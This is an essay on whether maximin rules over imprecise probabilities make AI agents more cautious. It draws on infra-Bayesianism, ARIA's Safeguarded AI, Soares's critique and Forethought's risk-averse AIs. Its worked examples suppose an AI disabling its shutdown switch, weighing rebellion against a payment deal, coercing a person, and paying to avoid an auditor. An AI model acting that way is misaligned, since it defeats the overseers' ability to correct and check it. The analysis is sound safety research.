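# Does imprecise decision-making make AI systems safer?

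## Beliefs as sets of probabilities, and what counts as safer

Imprecise probability models represent an agent's beliefs as a set of probability distributions. In expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, an agent has one distribution over the ways the world might be and should choose the act with the highest average utility. An agent with a set of distributions has no single average to maximise, so it needs a further rule for choosing. Some AI safety researchers favour ranking acts by their lowest average utility across the set, and they expect machines that choose this way to be more cautious and to cope better with their own mistakes about the world.

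Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, call the worst-case rule "safety-relevant" because an agent that follows it aims for a guaranteed minimum, whereas an ordinary agent aims for a predicted average. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, start from the problem that engineers cannot list every bad outcome in a complex environment, and so cannot program a machine to avoid them all. Cohen and Hutter therefore make their agent wary of dangers its designers never specified by having it maximise its worst-case expected reward over a set of models of the world.

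### The worst case over a set

Suppose a machine must either act or wait. Acting has a utility of 10 if it succeeds and −100 if it fails, and waiting has a utility of 0. If the probability of failure is p, the expected utility of acting is 10(1 − p) − 100p, or 10 − 110p, which is positive when p is below 1/11 (about 0.09). A *precise agent* has a single probability distribution and maximises expected utility. At p = 0.05, the expected utility of acting is 4.5, so it acts.

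Suppose, though, that the evidence supports only a range, with p somewhere between 0.01 and 0.15. A precise agent has to settle on one number. If it takes the midpoint, 0.08, acting is worth 1.2 and it acts; if it takes 0.12, acting is worth −3.2 and it waits. Any one number from the range is arbitrary, but the best choice depends on which number the agent picks. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) makes the same point with a coin whose chance of heads lies between 28% and 70%.

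An imprecise agent keeps the whole range. Its belief is a *credal set*, a set of probability distributions that is usually closed (it includes its boundary) and convex (it includes every weighted average of its members). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have a full set of precise opinions. Here the committee has one member for each p from 0.01 to 0.15. When new evidence arrives, each member normally updates by the rule of conditional probability, and the updated members make up the new set.

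The *lower expectation* of an act is the smallest expected value that any distribution in the credal set gives it. With C for the credal set and E_P(a) for the expected value of act a under distribution P:

L(a) = min { E_P(a) : P in C }

The *maximin rule* tells the agent to choose the act with the highest lower expectation:

choose a to maximise L(a)

Economists call the rule maxmin expected utility, and statisticians call it Gamma-maximin. The minimum expected utility is −6.5 for acting, at p = 0.15, and 0 for waiting, so the maximin agent waits. Troffaes describes the choice as a game against nature, in which nature picks whichever distribution in the set is worst for the agent and the agent does the best it can against that.

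The maximin rule's choices therefore depend heavily on the width of the set. The rule is the same as expected utility when the set contains a single distribution. If every possible distribution is included, it ranks acts by their worst single outcome, which here is −100 for acting and 0 for not acting. In between, the maximin agent acts only when the top of its range for p is below 1/11, and the bottom of the range makes no difference. In this choice it behaves exactly like a precise agent that is sure p is 0.15.

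### Other rules for the same beliefs

An agent with a credal set need not use maximin. *E-admissibility*, a rule due to the philosopher Isaac Levi, permits any option that has the highest expected value under at least one distribution in the set. Acting has the higher expected value at p = 0.05 and waiting does at p = 0.12, so the agent may do either. *Maximality*, which the statistician Peter Walley developed, excludes an option only if a single alternative has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. Neither acting nor waiting has the higher expected value across the whole range, so again the agent may do either. Troffaes notes that the two rules agree whenever there are only two options.

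With three options, maximin, E-admissibility and maximality can each give a different answer. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, gives an example. The world is in one of two states, and the probability of the first lies between 0.25 and 0.75. Option f has utility 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, option g has the reverse, and option h has utility 0.4 in both. Maximin selects h, because its lowest expected utility is 0.4, compared with 0.25 for f and g. E-admissibility excludes h, because at every probability either f or g has an expected utility of at least 0.5. Maximality permits all three, because no option beats another at every probability in the range. No precise agent with these utilities would choose h, however pessimistic its prior, which limits how far a precise agent can imitate a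 maximin one.

Under *minimax regret*, the agent works out how far each act falls short of the best act under each distribution in the set, then picks the act whose largest shortfall is smallest. Acting falls short by at most 6.5, at p = 0.15. Waiting falls short by as much as 8.9, at p = 0.01, because it passes up a very good bet. The agent therefore acts.

The benchmark matters because a closely related rule gives the opposite answer. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015) defines this rule, minimax expected regret, and *Weighted regret-based likelihood* (Halpern, 2013) sets out the calculation. The agent compares its act with the best act for the outcome that occurs, then averages the regret over outcomes. Acting has a regret of 100 when it fails, which averages 15 at worst. Waiting has a regret of 10 when acting would have gone well, which averages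 9.9 at worst. The agent therefore waits. The figures of 6.5 and 8.9 instead compare the agent with a rival who knows the probabilities but cannot foresee the outcome.

| Rule | Acting or waiting | Options f, g and h |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Waits (0 against −6.5) | Chooses h (0.4 against 0.25) |
| Minimax regret, by distribution | Acts (6.5 against 8.9) | Chooses h (0.35 against 0.5) |
| E-admissibility | May do either | May choose f or g |
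| Maximality | May do either | May choose any |

An agent with imprecise beliefs can therefore still take the gamble. The agent in the running example is cautious because it uses maximin. Under E-admissibility or maximality, it would be cautious only if the designer added a tie-breaking rule that made it so.

### Ambiguity and risk

*Ambiguity* is uncertainty about which probabilities are right. Some authors call it Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. *Ambiguity aversion* is a preference for acts whose outcome probabilities the agent knows over acts whose outcome probabilities it doesn't know. *Risk aversion* is a preference for less spread-out outcomes when the agent knows the probabilities. The two can produce the same behaviour, but the economist Daniel Ellsberg devised examples that distinguish them. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), he argued that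 many reasonable people, in some situations, choose in a way that fits no assignment of probabilities.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) retell the simpler example in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*. Urn A holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Urn B holds 100 balls, each red or black, in an unknown mix. A correct bet on the colour of a ball pays $100. People commonly have no preference between the colours in either urn, but prefer to bet on urn A whichever colour they choose. No single probability can account for this, because the chances of red and black in urn B must add up to one. At least one of them is therefore a half or more, and a bet on that colour would be at least as good as a bet on urn A. Risk aversion cannot account for the preference either. Every bet pays $100 or nothing, so a precise agent prefers the better chance of winning whatever its attitude to risk. A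 maximin agent with a credal set does fit the pattern, because its lowest chance of winning is a half with urn A and zero with urn B.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a one-urn version with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that red is more likely than blue, and the second implies the opposite. The maximin rule reproduces both preferences because it compares the bets by their lowest chance of winning. That chance is 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "blue or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow".

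Gilboa and Schmeidler also proved which principles of preference lead to the maximin rule. The usual independence principle holds that mixing two acts with the same third act never reverses a preference between them. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third act has the same outcome in every state. They add a principle of uncertainty aversion: if an agent is indifferent between two acts, a mixture of them must be at least as good as either. With urn B, for example, someone who tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on has exactly a one-half chance of winning, whatever the urn holds. An agent who satisfies these two principles and some routine ones (such as transitivity and continuity) chooses as if by maximin over a closed, convex set of distributions.

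But not everyone is averse to ambiguity. Hill (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty Aversion*, points out that when the urns contain ten colours instead of two, many people would rather bet on the unknown urn. Hill also covers a more general rule that gives weight α to an act's lowest expected value and 1 − α to its highest, with maximin at α = 1. In the running example, acting scores −6.5α + 8.9(1 − α), so the agent waits only if α exceeds about 0.58, and a mildly ambiguity-averse agent would still act.

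The same example shows how to tell the two attitudes apart in a machine. Suppose the machine learns that p is exactly 0.05, which removes the ambiguity. A maximin agent now acts, because acting has an expected value of 4.5. A risk-averse precise agent that treats the loss of 100 as if it were 250 values acting at 9.5 − 12.5 = −3, so it keeps waiting. Waiting is therefore poor evidence of ambiguity aversion unless someone has also varied how much the machine knows about the probabilities while holding the stakes fixed.

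### When the truth is missing from the hypotheses

A learning agent starts with hypotheses about its environment and changes how much weight it gives each one as data arrive. *Realizability* is the assumption that the true environment is among those hypotheses. Aryal and colleagues note that the strongest guarantees for Bayesian learners depend on this assumption. They think it implausible for a machine operating in the real world, because the world includes the machine itself and other systems at least as complicated.

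*Misspecification* means that the agent's hypotheses don't include the true environment, or that its prior gives the truth far too little weight. For example, a precise agent might consider only p = 0.01 and p = 0.05 when the true value is 0.15. More data will make it surer of 0.05, and it will keep acting, expecting to gain 4.5 each time but losing 6.5 on average. If it had given 0.15 a tiny prior weight, it would eventually have recovered, though perhaps only after several losses of 100. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents whose hypotheses are sets of distributions, to address this problem.

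A learner's *regret* is how much less it earned than a stated benchmark policy would have. Aryal and colleagues' benchmark is the best policy for someone with full knowledge of the true world. An agent can therefore build up regret by being too cautious as well as by being reckless. If p is really 0.05, an agent that waits a hundred times never causes a failure but has a regret of 450.

### Safer in what respect, and than what

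In the plainest sense, a safer agent takes fewer catastrophic acts. A machine that does nothing takes none, so a low catastrophe rate means little without knowing what the agent gave up to achieve it and which agents it was compared with. In one simulation by Aryal and colleagues, the agent chooses repeatedly between two options, and in risky worlds the option that usually pays better occasionally loses 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, the imprecise agent had a catastrophe rate of 4%, the same as a precise agent whose prior matched that 99%. A precise agent whose prior put the share of risky worlds at 1% had a rate of 65%. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the imprecise agent's caution made it do worse, with a median regret of 39.6 compared with 0.4 for a precise agent with the right prior. A risk-averse agent would be another useful comparison, since it may also avoid the dangerous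 option without using a credal set.

Safety can also mean that the machine asks for help or defers. Cohen and Hutter's agent may defer to a mentor, which could be a person or a policy already known to be safe. In the running example, suppose a supervisor can tell for certain whether acting would fail, and asking lowers the payoff by c. The precise agent at p = 0.05 asks if c is below 5, because the information is worth that much. The maximin agent asks if c is below 8.5, but so does a precise agent with p = 0.15. If an experiment found that maximin agents ask more than precise ones, the experimenters would still need to show that a more pessimistic prior could not have had the same effect.

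The payoffs themselves can also be wrong, because developers often train a system on a learned reward, which is a model's estimate of what people want. This allows *reward hacking*, in which the system scores highly on that estimate without doing what the reward was meant to measure. In machine learning, *pessimism* means valuing an option by a low estimate that falls as uncertainty about the option rises. Suppose five reward models score a plan, four at 10 and one at −20, and doing nothing scores 0. An agent that uses the average, 4, would choose the plan, while a pessimistic agent that uses the minimum, −20, would do nothing. A fair test of pessimism compares these two agents, because an improvement over an agent with only one reward model might come from having five. A risk-averse agent that averages the scores but penalises spread might also reject the plan, so isolating the effect of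 taking the worst case requires a comparison with that agent too. Taking the minimum does not expose a flaw that all five models share, such as one that leads them all to score a bad plan at 10.

A machine may also count as safer if it still performs well when conditions change between training and use. A credal set helps to the extent that it covers the new conditions. With a range from 0.01 to 0.15, the maximin agent waits and loses nothing if p turns out to be 0.12, whereas the precise agent at 0.05 acts and loses 3.2 on average. With a range from 0.01 to 0.08, the maximin agent acts, since its worst case is an average gain of 1.2. If p then rises to 0.3, both agents lose 23 on average each time they act. Whoever chose the wider range knew or guessed that failure might become more common, and in a fair test the precise agent's designer would have the same information when setting its prior.

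## The argument that ambiguity aversion makes an agent cautious

Researchers who work on infra-Bayesianism value the maximin rule mainly because it guarantees a minimum expected value. If the true environment fits one of the agent's hypotheses, and the agent can learn which one, the agent will eventually get at least the lowest expected value that hypothesis allows. Vanessa Kosoy has given this as the reason for using the worst case, since an agent that assumed the best case would have no such guarantee. Aryal and colleagues add that maximising an average may be the wrong goal when the agent's models are wrong or its environment reacts to its policy.

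An agent might, however, secure a high floor on its earnings by doing something drastic, so having a floor is not the same as being cautious. Cohen and Hutter claim more directly that pessimism leads to conservative behaviour.

David Dalrymple, who designed the Safeguarded AI programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), proposes checking AI systems against the worst case, whatever decision rule the systems themselves use. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple 2024) describes a "gatekeeper" that approves an autonomous system only with a proof that the probability of an unsafe course of events is below a fixed limit under every member of a family of plausible starting conditions. In the example of acting or waiting, where the probability of failure lies between 0.01 and 0.15, a gatekeeper with a limit of 0.10 would reject acting, while a check that used the single estimate 0.05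 would approve it.

Dalrymple considers it a form of "epistemic conservatism" to leave some possibilities without probabilities, on the grounds that not every set of possibilities comes with a natural probability distribution. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which he co-wrote, names handling both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty as a key challenge.

Dalrymple has since become a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann now directs the programme, which has £59 million of backing, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. In her updated *Safeguarded AI* thesis (May 2026), Ammann moves £18 million from machine learning to mathematical tools because AI advanced faster than expected. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely. She still wants a modelling framework that represents both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, and the programme runs until the end of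 2027. However, its eight newest projects test whether AI can help prove that software and hardware are secure, not whether an imprecise agent behaves cautiously.

### The argument in steps

The argument for expecting caution from a maximin agent has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The agent knows least about the outcome probabilities of acts unlike anything in its experience.
2. Its credal set contains a distribution under which such a novel act is disastrous.
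3. The agent has a fallback, such as waiting or asking for help, whose value it knows well and can tolerate.
4. A maximin agent therefore prefers the fallback to the novel act.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Suppose one distribution in the set gives the novel act an expected value of −50, while every distribution gives the fallback at least −1. The novel act's lower expectation is −50 or less and the fallback's is −1 or more, so an agent that compares lower expectations chooses the fallback. A precise agent that gave the disastrous distribution a weight of 1% might choose the novel act for a small gain. Cohen and Hutter prove a similar result for an agent that has a mentor and whose models include the true environment.

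The agent would refuse an act if it had a safe fallback and the act would be disastrous under one of the probability distributions it considers. The link between novelty and ambiguity is meant to make the agent selective, so that it continues familiar work and becomes less cautious as it learns.

### Whether novel acts are the ambiguous ones

A credal set doesn't automatically widen when an agent considers something unfamiliar. Models trained on the same records may share a flaw, as the five reward models described earlier did, and so all predict that an act far outside those records is safe when it isn't. A maximin agent that used their predictions as its credal set would take the act.

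Familiar acts can also stay ambiguous for a long time if a rare failure would be very harmful. Suppose a routine act earns 10 when it works and loses 1,000 when it fails, so it is worth doing only if the probability of failure is below about 1%. After 100 trials without a failure, a standard 95% confidence interval for that probability still extends to about 3%. If the designer uses that interval as the credal set, the act has a lower expectation of about −20, and the agent abandons it even though it has never failed. About 300 trials without a failure would be enough to change the agent's choice, but it will not run them itself because it has stopped performing the act.

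### Whether the set contains the disaster

The maximin rule gives no protection against an outcome that every distribution in the set leaves out. If none of a cleaning robot's models includes the possibility that a solvent gives off toxic fumes, the lowest prediction ignores the fumes just as the average does. In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, which Dalrymple proofread, Kolly and Segerie explain an earlier version of his proposal and acknowledge this limit. They expect infra-Bayesianism to help with possibilities that people have thought of but cannot assign a probability to, but not to solve the problem of facts that nobody has considered.

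Dalrymple planned to deal with omissions in other ways. Human experts would audit the models, and monitors would compare the models with incoming data while the system ran. In one design, a backup controller takes over whenever a safety check fails or runs out of time. These are sensible precautions, but developers could add them to a precise agent too.

Another response is to enlarge the set until it must contain the disaster. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* includes, at the far end of its scale of world models, the option of using no model and requiring safety in every possible world. A maximin agent with a set that wide would find a possible disaster for every act, including the fallback. If the disasters were equally bad, maximin would give the agent no reason to prefer one act to another.

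A reader raised a version of this problem in an online discussion of infra-Bayesianism. An agent is choosing between slot machines, but a meteor might come through the ceiling whatever it does. Alexander Appel replied that the agent could give 95% weight to the game proceeding normally and 5% to a hypothesis on which anything could happen, meteor included. Every choice has the same worst case if anything can happen, so that hypothesis makes no difference to the decision. For example, if the machines pay 6 and 4 on average and the meteor counts as −1,000, they score:

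0.95 × 6 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −44.3

0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −46.2

The agent picks the better machine, just as it would if meteors didn't exist.

One reply was that some acts, such as saying tearful goodbyes, would still be worth something if the meteor hit. Suppose goodbyes are worth 1 on a normal day and raise the value of a meteor day from −1,000 to −998. An agent whose set of probabilities runs from a certain meteor to no meteor compares −998 with −1,000 and says goodbye every day. Appel accepted this for an agent with full Knightian uncertainty about the meteor. With the 95% and 5% weights, however, goodbyes score −48.95 and the agent plays the better machine.

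Appel's solution weakens the argument for caution. Suppose the agent gives 95% weight to the hypothesis that acting earns 10, and 5% to the hypothesis that acting could do anything, with −100 as the worst result. Acting scores 9.5 − 5 = 4.5 and waiting scores 0, so the agent acts. A precise agent that puts the probability of failure at 0.05 gives acting the same score. Under this solution, the imprecise agent's caution depends on the 5% weight, which someone has to choose just as they would choose an ordinary prior.

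### When doing nothing is the ambiguous option

Waiting can be the more ambiguous option. Suppose an AI system that runs an electricity grid sees readings it cannot interpret. If it waits, there is a probability between 0 and 0.3 of a blackout, which would mean a loss of 100. If it disconnects a city district, the loss is 20 for certain. A precise agent that puts the probability of a blackout at 0.1 waits, because its expected loss is 10. A maximin agent disconnects the district, because the lower expectation is −30 for waiting and −20 for disconnecting. It would accept any certain loss smaller than 30 to avoid the ambiguous one, even if the real probability of a blackout were close to zero.

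A designer can prevent this by giving inaction a special status. One of Dalrymple's sample specifications counts a harm only if the person would have escaped it had the AI done nothing. A system that does nothing therefore passes whatever happens to the grid. This protection comes from the specification, so it would remain even if the model contained a single distribution.

Dalrymple had earlier proposed, in *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), penalising an AI system for making the world depart from the status quo. By default, this would give the system an incentive to take control of things so that they went as expected. His solution was to give the system a lot of Knightian uncertainty about human decisions. He argued that the system could then best limit the largest possible departure by not interfering with people. A commenter asked how he would define the departure, and how the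 system would achieve its goals while leaving people alone.

Whether a maximin agent leaves people alone depends on what it measures departures from. Suppose a person may turn left or right and the agent has no idea which. If it measures departures from what the person would have done anyway, leaving them alone causes none, while forcing them left causes one if they would have turned right, so the agent leaves them alone. If it measures departures from a fixed forecast that the person turns left, leaving them alone might produce a departure and forcing them left cannot, so the agent forces them left, even though its ambiguity is the same.

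In these cases, "worst" means worst by the agent's own utility function. If developers have given the agent the wrong goals, ambiguity aversion makes it guard against outcomes that are bad by those goals. Consider an agent that only wants to make paperclips and faces the same numbers as the grid controller. The probability that its operators will switch it off is between 0 and 0.3, and it would lose 100 units of utility if they did. It can disable the switch for a guaranteed loss of 20. An agent with a precise probability of 0.1 expects to lose 10 if it leaves the switch alone, so it does. A maximin agent uses the worst probability, 0.3, which gives an expected loss of 30, so it disables the switch. An agent that was also unsure which goals were right might defer to its operators, but following the maximin rule does not make an agent unsure of its goals.

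### How a pessimistic prior can have the same effect

A precise agent with a suitably pessimistic prior can make any single choice that a maximin agent makes, provided that both may randomise among their acts. This follows from the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved for two-player zero-sum games in 1928. Let C be a closed, convex credal set over finitely many states, and let A contain a finite list of acts and every random mixture of them. Then:

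max over a in A of [ min over P in C of E_P(a) ] = min over P in C of [ max over a in A of E_P(a) ]

The left side is the highest lower expectation that the agent can secure, and the maximin act a\* achieves it. The right side is the expected value of the best act under P\*, the distribution that makes that value smallest. Both sides equal V. No act has an expected value above V under P\*, and a\* has an expected value of at least V under every distribution in the set, including P\*. So a\* is a best act for a precise agent that believes P\*, which statisticians call a *least favourable prior*. In the grid example, any blackout probability from 0.2 to 0.3 is least favourable, and a precise agent that believed 0.3 would also disconnect the district.

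Randomising changes the result in the earlier example, where maximin chose option h, worth 0.4 in both states, and no precise agent would. If the maximin agent could toss a coin between f and g, which each pay 1 in a different state, its expected value would be 0.5 in each state, so it wouldn't choose h either. The least favourable prior gives each state a probability of 0.5. Under that prior, f, g and the coin toss are equally good, so a precise agent might pick f, whose lower expectation is only 0.25.

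A more important difference is that the least favourable prior changes with the decision. Suppose a coin's chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and a ticket that costs 50 cents pays $1.10 on heads. The ticket's lower expectation is 0.4 × 1.10 − 0.50, a loss of 6 cents, so a maximin agent refuses it. The agent refuses the matching ticket on tails for the same reason. A precise agent that cares only about expected money refuses the heads ticket if it puts the chance of heads below about 0.45, and the tails ticket if it puts that chance above about 0.55. No single prior leads it to refuse both. If someone offers the two tickets as a pair, the maximin agent buys them, because together they make 10 cents whichever way the coin lands.

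A developer who wants caution in one known decision can therefore get it from a precise agent with a more pessimistic prior. With the maximin rule, the developer doesn't have to find a new prior for each decision, although someone still has to set the range of probabilities. But an agent following the rule can act on a different implicit prior in each decision, and critics have argued that this exposes it to sure losses over a sequence of choices.

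### Soares's case against the maximin rule

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares has argued that the maximin rule doesn't produce the caution that makes it attractive. He illustrates this with a game in which the agent must open drawer A or drawer B without knowing which of two boxes it faces (*Knightian uncertainty*, 2014).

| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of gaining $99,300 (average $3) | Gain $2 |
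| Box 2 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of gaining $99,500 (average $5) | Gain $10 |

The agent has no probabilities for which box it faces, but it knows the odds inside each one. The lower expectation is $3 for drawer A and $2 for drawer B. A maximin agent that cares only about expected money therefore opens drawer A, and loses $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100. A precise agent with the same attitude to money opens drawer B unless it is more than five-sixths sure that it faces Box 1. The maximin agent is cautious only about uncertainty that it classes as ambiguous, and still takes large risks when it knows the odds.

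The example depends on the odds being exact. If the chance of the big prize might be 0.9% instead of 1%, drawer A could lose about $97 on average, and the maximin agent would switch to drawer B. AI systems rarely have such precise odds for real-world events, so the example is weaker against an agent that treats nearly all its uncertainty as ambiguous. But such an agent is also more likely to conclude that every act could end in disaster, as in the meteor example.

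Soares thinks an agent's caution should come from its utilities. He would choose a guaranteed $100 over a bet that costs him $898 if a thousand-sided die lands on 1 and pays $101 otherwise. The bet is worth a tenth of a cent more on average, but the pain of losing $898 outweighs the extra money. If the same numbers were units of utility, he would take the bet, because utility already includes the pain. On this view, a designer who wants a machine to avoid disasters should give them suitably low utilities. That is difficult if the designer cannot list the disasters, as Cohen and Hutter assume. Pessimism can replace the list only if some model in the agent's set predicts a low reward for the disaster.

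Soares also denies that an agent can stay safe by refusing bets, since "inaction is a choice" with its own odds. Every option the grid controller has, including doing nothing, is a bet.

He complains that a maximin agent must play defensively forever, even if things keep going well for it. This is true for some credal sets. Suppose a tennis match is over, and the agent's set runs from certainty that one player won to certainty that the other did. The agent will refuse to bet on either player, even at odds of a billion to one in its favour. But many credal sets narrow with experience. If an agent watches repeated tosses of a coin, and none of the distributions in its set starts out too extreme, its range of probabilities for heads shrinks and it starts to accept good bets. The complaint has more force when no available data could reduce the ambiguity.

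Soares accepts that people might use maximin as a rule of thumb because they are overconfident and because most goods are worth less to them the more they have. Learned systems can also be overconfident, and their rewards can be wrong. Anyone who supports using maximin in machines for these reasons needs evidence that it corrects such errors better than a more pessimistic prior or a larger penalty for disasters.

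### The separate case for risk-averse AIs

A recent proposal puts the caution into the utilities, as Soares recommends. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) makes the case for training AI systems to treat resources as having diminishing marginal value, so that each extra dollar matters less than the last. Its recommended utility function for wealth w is:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

With α = 0.01 and wealth in dollars, a guaranteed $40 has a utility of 0.33 and an even chance of $100 or nothing has an expected utility of 0.32, so the system takes the $40.

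The purpose is to make cooperation attractive to a system whose goals have turned out wrong. Suppose such a system thinks it has a 50% chance of winning vast resources by rebelling, and a 51% chance that people would honour a promised payment. Its utility can never exceed 1, so rebellion is worth at most 0.5. Forethought calculates that an offer of about $394 would be enough to make the system cooperate, or about 10 cents a day if it discounts future payments at 10% a year. If the system valued resources linearly, developers would have to offer it more than half the universe.

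Ambiguity aversion doesn't have this effect. Suppose a system values resources linearly, is certain that people would pay it, and puts the chance of a successful rebellion between 0.3 and 0.7. Under maximin, rebellion is worth 30% of the universe, so people would still have to pay the system an astronomical amount to cooperate. The payment in Forethought's example is small because large amounts of resources add almost nothing to the system's utility, and a credal set doesn't change how much the system values resources.

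Ambiguity aversion could even prevent a deal with a risk-averse system. With α = 0.01 again and the chance of a successful rebellion still between 0.3 and 0.7, maximin lowers the necessary offer to about $89 if the system knows that the chance of payment is 51%. But if the system trusts people less and puts the chance of payment between 0.2 and 0.9, no payment is large enough, because maximin compares a worst case of at most 0.2 for cooperating with one of 0.3 for rebelling. A precise system that used the midpoints of both ranges would cooperate for about $240. A long record of kept promises, which Forethought recommends for building trust, could make a deal with the maximin system possible again by raising the bottom of the range for payment above 0.3.

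## What happens over a sequence of choices

A maximin agent may refuse two coin tickets offered one at a time, even though it would buy them as a pair. In 2010, the philosopher Adam Elga argued from this kind of behaviour that no decision rule suits imprecise beliefs, so a rational agent's beliefs should be precise. *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories* (Bradley 2019) sets out Elga's example and the main replies.

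### Elga's two bets

Someone offers an agent two bets on the same event, H, one after the other, and the agent learns nothing in between. Bet A loses 10 if H happens and wins 15 otherwise. Bet B wins 15 if H happens and loses 10 otherwise. Taking both gives a sure gain of 5.

If the agent puts the probability of H between 0.1 and 0.8, the lowest expected payoff is −5 for bet A (at 0.8) and −7.5 for bet B (at 0.1). An agent that applies maximin to each offer separately refuses both and gets nothing. A precise agent that cares only about expected money always takes at least one of them, because A is worth taking whenever the probability of H is below 0.6 and B whenever it is above 0.4.

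The maximin agent can get the 5 by planning ahead. Once it holds A, adding B raises its lower expectation from −5 to a sure 5, so it would take B. If it refused A, it would refuse B too. Taking A therefore leads to 5 and refusing it leads to 0, so the agent takes A. Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich gave this reply, and Elga accepted it in an erratum.

Planning helps only an agent that expects the second offer. If it thinks B will come with probability q, taking A is worth 5q − 5(1 − q), which is positive only when q is above a half. An agent that thinks the second offer is unlikely still misses the sure gain.

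Sarah Moss, Susanna Rinard and Rohan Sud have each proposed a different decision rule that avoids refusing both bets. All three rules exclude refusing both because no single distribution in the set recommends it. Bradley objects that the rules exclude ambiguity aversion for the same reason. He takes the two choices from the one-urn version of Ellsberg's example and offers them in turn, with a separate draw for each. A maximin agent chooses the known odds both times. No single distribution favours both choices, so none of the three rules can justify them. An agent following one of these rules would not refuse both of Elga's bets, but it would also lose the preference for known odds that was supposed to make it cautious.

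Refusing both bets merely forgoes a gain if refusal leaves things as they were, but it can be a safety problem when the bets are precautions. For example, a chemical plant might have one of two faults. Opening the first valve prevents 15 units of damage under one fault and adds 10 under the other, and opening the second does the reverse. Opening both prevents a net 5 units of damage under either fault, but a controller that assesses the valves one at a time leaves both shut.

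Missing a sure gain is also different from accepting a sure loss. Wheeler explains in *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability* that an agent whose buying price for a bet is lower than its selling price must avoid sure losses but may forgo a sure gain. Critics have nevertheless argued that imprecise agents are open to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets certain to lose money overall.

Bradley (2012), in *Dutch Book Arguments and Imprecise Probabilities*, answers the critics with an urn of 100 marbles, 30 red and the rest yellow or blue in unknown proportion. One marble is drawn. A ticket that pays 1 if it isn't red costs 0.60, and tickets that pay 1 if it isn't blue or isn't yellow cost 0.90 each. Exactly two tickets will pay, so a buyer of all three spends 2.40 to get back 2. The critics' argument assumes that an agent unwilling to pay 0.10 for a bet on yellow must be willing to pay 0.90 for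 a bet against it. A maximin agent that puts the probability of yellow between 0 and 0.7 refuses both, so it never buys all three tickets. Bradley concedes that if the agent had to take one side of every bet, it would have to act as if it had precise probabilities or face a sure loss. This matters for a machine like the grid controller, which can't avoid a bet by doing nothing.

### When information makes the agent worse off

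Bradley's defence covers bets that the agent accepts before it learns anything. Learning creates a more serious problem. For example, an agent might be offered a bet on a fair coin that wins 3 on heads and loses 1 on tails, so its expected value is 1. The agent knows nothing about an unrelated claim, X, and its probability for X runs from 0 to 1. Someone who knows how the coin landed and whether X is true tells the agent only whether the two match, where a match means heads and X is true, or tails and X is false.

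Take a member of the credal set that gives X a probability of x. After the agent hears that the two agree, that member's probability for heads is:

(x/2) / (x/2 + (1 − x)/2) = x

If they disagree, the member's probability for heads is 1 − x. Every member started with a probability of one half for heads, but x can be anything from 0 to 1, so after either answer the agent's probability for heads ranges from 0 to 1. This widening is called *dilation*. The bet's lower expectation drops from 1 to −1, so the agent refuses the bet whichever answer it hears.

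The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a defence of dilation in terms of the committee. The answer is evidence about the coin for anyone who has an opinion about X, so committee members who disagree about X should come to disagree about the coin. Each member updates reasonably, but the agent as a whole may still choose badly.

An agent that doesn't look ahead can make choices that guarantee it loses money. It would pay 0.90 for the bet, then pay another 0.90 to hand it back whichever answer it hears, losing 1.80 in total. This is also a safety problem, because anyone who controls what the agent learns could use the same trick to drain its resources.

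An agent that does look ahead expects to refuse the bet once it has heard the answer. It would then lose a bet worth 1, so it would give up almost 1 to avoid hearing the answer. A precise agent would never do this, because free information cannot lower its expected utility, as the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. If x is 0.9, for example, a precise agent takes the bet when the two agree, since it is then worth 2.6, and refuses it when they disagree, since it would then be worth −0.6. Hearing the answer raises the agent's average gain from 1 to 1.3.

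According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele have suggested that part of Good's result still holds for imprecise agents. In the coin example, the harm depends on how wide the range is. If x lay between 0.3 and 0.7, the bet's lower expectation would be 0.2 after either answer, so the agent would still take it and have no reason to avoid the information.

The coin example has the same structure as an audit. Suppose an AI system has a plan that is equally likely to succeed, gaining 3, or fail, losing 1. An auditor will predict which, and X is the claim that the prediction is right. If the system has no idea how reliable the auditor is, it will abandon the plan whatever the auditor predicts, so a system that looks ahead would give up almost 1 to keep the auditor away.

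Partial knowledge of the auditor may not change this. If the system knows that the auditor is right between 60% and 90% of the time, it will go ahead after a prediction of success and stop after a prediction of failure. The lower expectation of that policy is 0.5 × (4 × 0.6 − 1) = 0.7, compared with 1 for going ahead without an audit. The system would therefore give up as much as 0.3 in payoff to avoid a fairly good auditor. It would give up payoff to get an audit only if it were sure that the auditor was right more than 75% of the time.

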